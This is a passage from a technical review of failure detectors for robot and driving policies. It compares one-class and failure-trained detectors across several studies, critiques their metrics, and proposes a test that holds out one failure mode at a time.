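These figures have no error bars, and a held-out task had only 40 rollouts, about 15 of them failures. One more missed failure would lower balanced accuracy in that split by about three points. Some of the tasks are also very similar. In one the robot puts a yellow cube into a container, and in another it does the same with a green cube, so holding out the green-cube task is hardly different from testing on new rollouts of a task seen in training. This may be why SAFE-MLP did so much better on new tasks here than on the 13 varied tasks in *SAFE*, although the two studies use different measures.

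### New environments: a few demonstrations in an unfamiliar room

A home robot might learn a chore in the manufacturer's laboratory and then see its new owner do it a few times. *Few-shot imitation* policies are designed to take the owner's demonstrations as an extra input instead of being retrained. In *AED*, Yeh, Hung and colleagues tested whether a failure detector can also use new demonstrations without retraining.

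They built seven simulated tasks, such as closing a drawer and moving a glass cup, with 322 environments for training and 153 for testing. The test environments had different backgrounds and objects. To collect failures for training, they interfered with a near-perfect controller at a critical moment, such as when it grasped an object, so they knew exactly when each failure began. The test failures came from three trained policies making their own mistakes, so the test may have included failure modes that nobody had staged.

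A detector trained on a near-perfect controller may flag a trained policy simply because it moves differently. Yeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly dropping, repeating and swapping frames in the training rollouts to imitate faster, slower and jerkier movement.

They compared five detectors. The only one-class detector measures how far the current image is from the average of the demonstration images. The other four learned from failures as well. Averaged over all 21 combinations of task and policy, the areas under the ROC curve are:

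| Detector | Input | Learned from failures? | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVDDED | Current image and demonstrations | No | 52% |
| TaskEmbED | Current image and demonstrations | Yes | 66% |
| LSTMED | Rollout so far | Yes | 67% |
| DCTED | Rollout so far and demonstrations | Yes | 67% |
| PrObe | The policy's internal features for the rollout so far and the demonstrations | Yes | 78% |

The one-class detector was no better than guessing on average. In nine of the 21 combinations its area was below 50%, so it tended to give successful rollouts higher anomaly scores than failed ones. Yeh and colleagues had predicted that such methods would work poorly, because normal scenes in a new environment are unlike anything in the training data. The detector had access to demonstrations from the new environment, but this did not fix the problem. The demonstrator and the robot can look different,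 which also increases the distance between their images even when the robot performs the task correctly.

TaskEmbED is the fairest comparison with SVDDED because both evaluate one image at a time. TaskEmbED scored 14 points higher, which suggests that examples of failure help even when the surroundings change. But one-class detectors vary a lot, and SVDDED is a simple one. FoMo-FD, the surgical detector that tracks how a scene changes over time, might have done better.

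PrObe, the detector that Yeh and colleagues propose, had the largest area under the curve in 15 of the 21 combinations. Like SAFE, it uses the policy's internal features rather than the raw images. It did poorly on failures that closely resembled success, such as a drawer left open by a small gap. The main comparison has no error bars.

In a small follow-up experiment on a button-pressing task, a controller moved the arm back to a safe position whenever the alarm sounded, then let the policy continue. The policy succeeded in 80.6% of attempts without an alarm, 82.2% with PrObe and 71.7% with DCTED. Interruptions from false alarms probably spoiled some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, though the success rates varied by 10 to 21 points around these averages.

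### New environments: describing known failures in words

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) stores information about failures as text, rather than in the weights of a trained classifier. A vision-language model generates a probable cause for each recorded failure, and a language model groups these explanations into named failure modes, such as "rear-end collisions" for cars or "thin protruding objects" for an indoor robot. At run time, another model uses this list and the latest images to predict whether a failure is about to occur.

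They compared this monitor with classifiers trained on labelled failures. For driving, the classifier was the best entry in a crash prediction competition. The test used 200 dashcam videos from a familiar dataset and 200 from a separate crash dataset. All the cars had human drivers. For indoor navigation, the test used 326 runs of a simulated robot in familiar surroundings and 300 in a different building. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

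| Monitor | Driving, familiar | Driving, new dataset | Navigation, familiar | Navigation, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 65.3 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 22.4 |
| Language model with examples of normal and unusual scenes | 12.3 | 49.7 | 40.0 | 27.2 |
| Vision-language model without the list | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| Vision-language model with the list | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

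Both trained classifiers lost most of their performance in the new setting. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a classifier trained on failures can depend heavily on the surroundings where those failures occurred. The drop in F1 score doesn't show whether the classifiers missed crashes, raised false alarms or used a threshold that no longer suited the data, and each problem would need a different remedy.

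F1 also depends on the proportion of videos that contain a crash, which Gupta and colleagues do not report. If half did, an alarm that always sounded would score 67%, slightly more than the trained classifier scored on familiar driving videos. Different proportions in the two datasets could explain why the other three driving monitors scored higher on the new dataset than on the familiar one.

The comparison with and without the list is more reliable, because both monitors were tested on the same videos. Adding the list raised the score by 17 points on familiar driving videos and 8 on new ones, and by about 10 in both navigation tests. The list therefore helped in new environments too, but the new recordings probably contained many of the listed failures, since rear-end collisions happen everywhere. It would take a separate test to show whether the list also helps with failures that are not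 on it, or makes the model worse at detecting them. Ye, Chen and Zheng found that labelled anomalies can make trained detectors worse at detecting other kinds.

### Withholding one failure mode at a time

In all four studies, the researchers held out tasks or environments but did not control which failure modes appeared in testing. Yeh and colleagues leave previously unseen errors to future work. The FAIL-Detect comparison also does not show whether a classifier trained on failures can detect new kinds of failure, because it included no such classifier.

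One-class detectors are always tested on unseen failures, because they are trained without examples of failure. But FoMo-FD's results on 20 kinds of surgical failure, for example, don't show how well a discriminator trained on 19 of those kinds would detect the twentieth.

A direct test could work as follows:

1. Sort the recorded failures into modes.
2. Choose one mode, say collisions with the elbow, and remove all its examples from the data used for training and tuning.
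3. Train a discriminator on the successes and the remaining failures, and a one-class detector on the successes alone.
4. Set both thresholds to give the same false alarm rate on new successes.
5. Count how many elbow collisions each detector catches, then put them back and repeat with the next mode.

Training another discriminator on every failure mode would show how much the missing examples matter. Suppose it catches 90% of elbow collisions in new rollouts and the one-class detector catches 65%. If the discriminator trained without elbow collisions catches 80%, what it learned from drops and misses also helps it detect elbow collisions. If it catches 40%, training on the other failures has made it worse at detecting elbow collisions than using no failure data.

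The result of a test on unseen failure modes depends on how finely the experimenter divides the failures. If dropping the block early and dropping it late count as separate modes, withholding one leaves very similar examples in the training data, and the test is little harder than one with new rollouts. Gupta and colleagues' sorting method could help with large collections. On a set of robot failures that experts had already divided into eight modes, it recovered all eight and assigned individual failures to its own categories with an F1 score of 86%. Some failures that should be withheld would still be mislabelled and left in the training data, so a person would need to check the assignments.

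Each failure mode also needs enough examples. The FoMo-FD test has 320 failures, an average of 16 per mode. If a detector catches 80% of 16 failures, the true rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, which is too much to distinguish most of the detectors compared here. With 100 failures per mode, the uncertainty falls to about 8 points.
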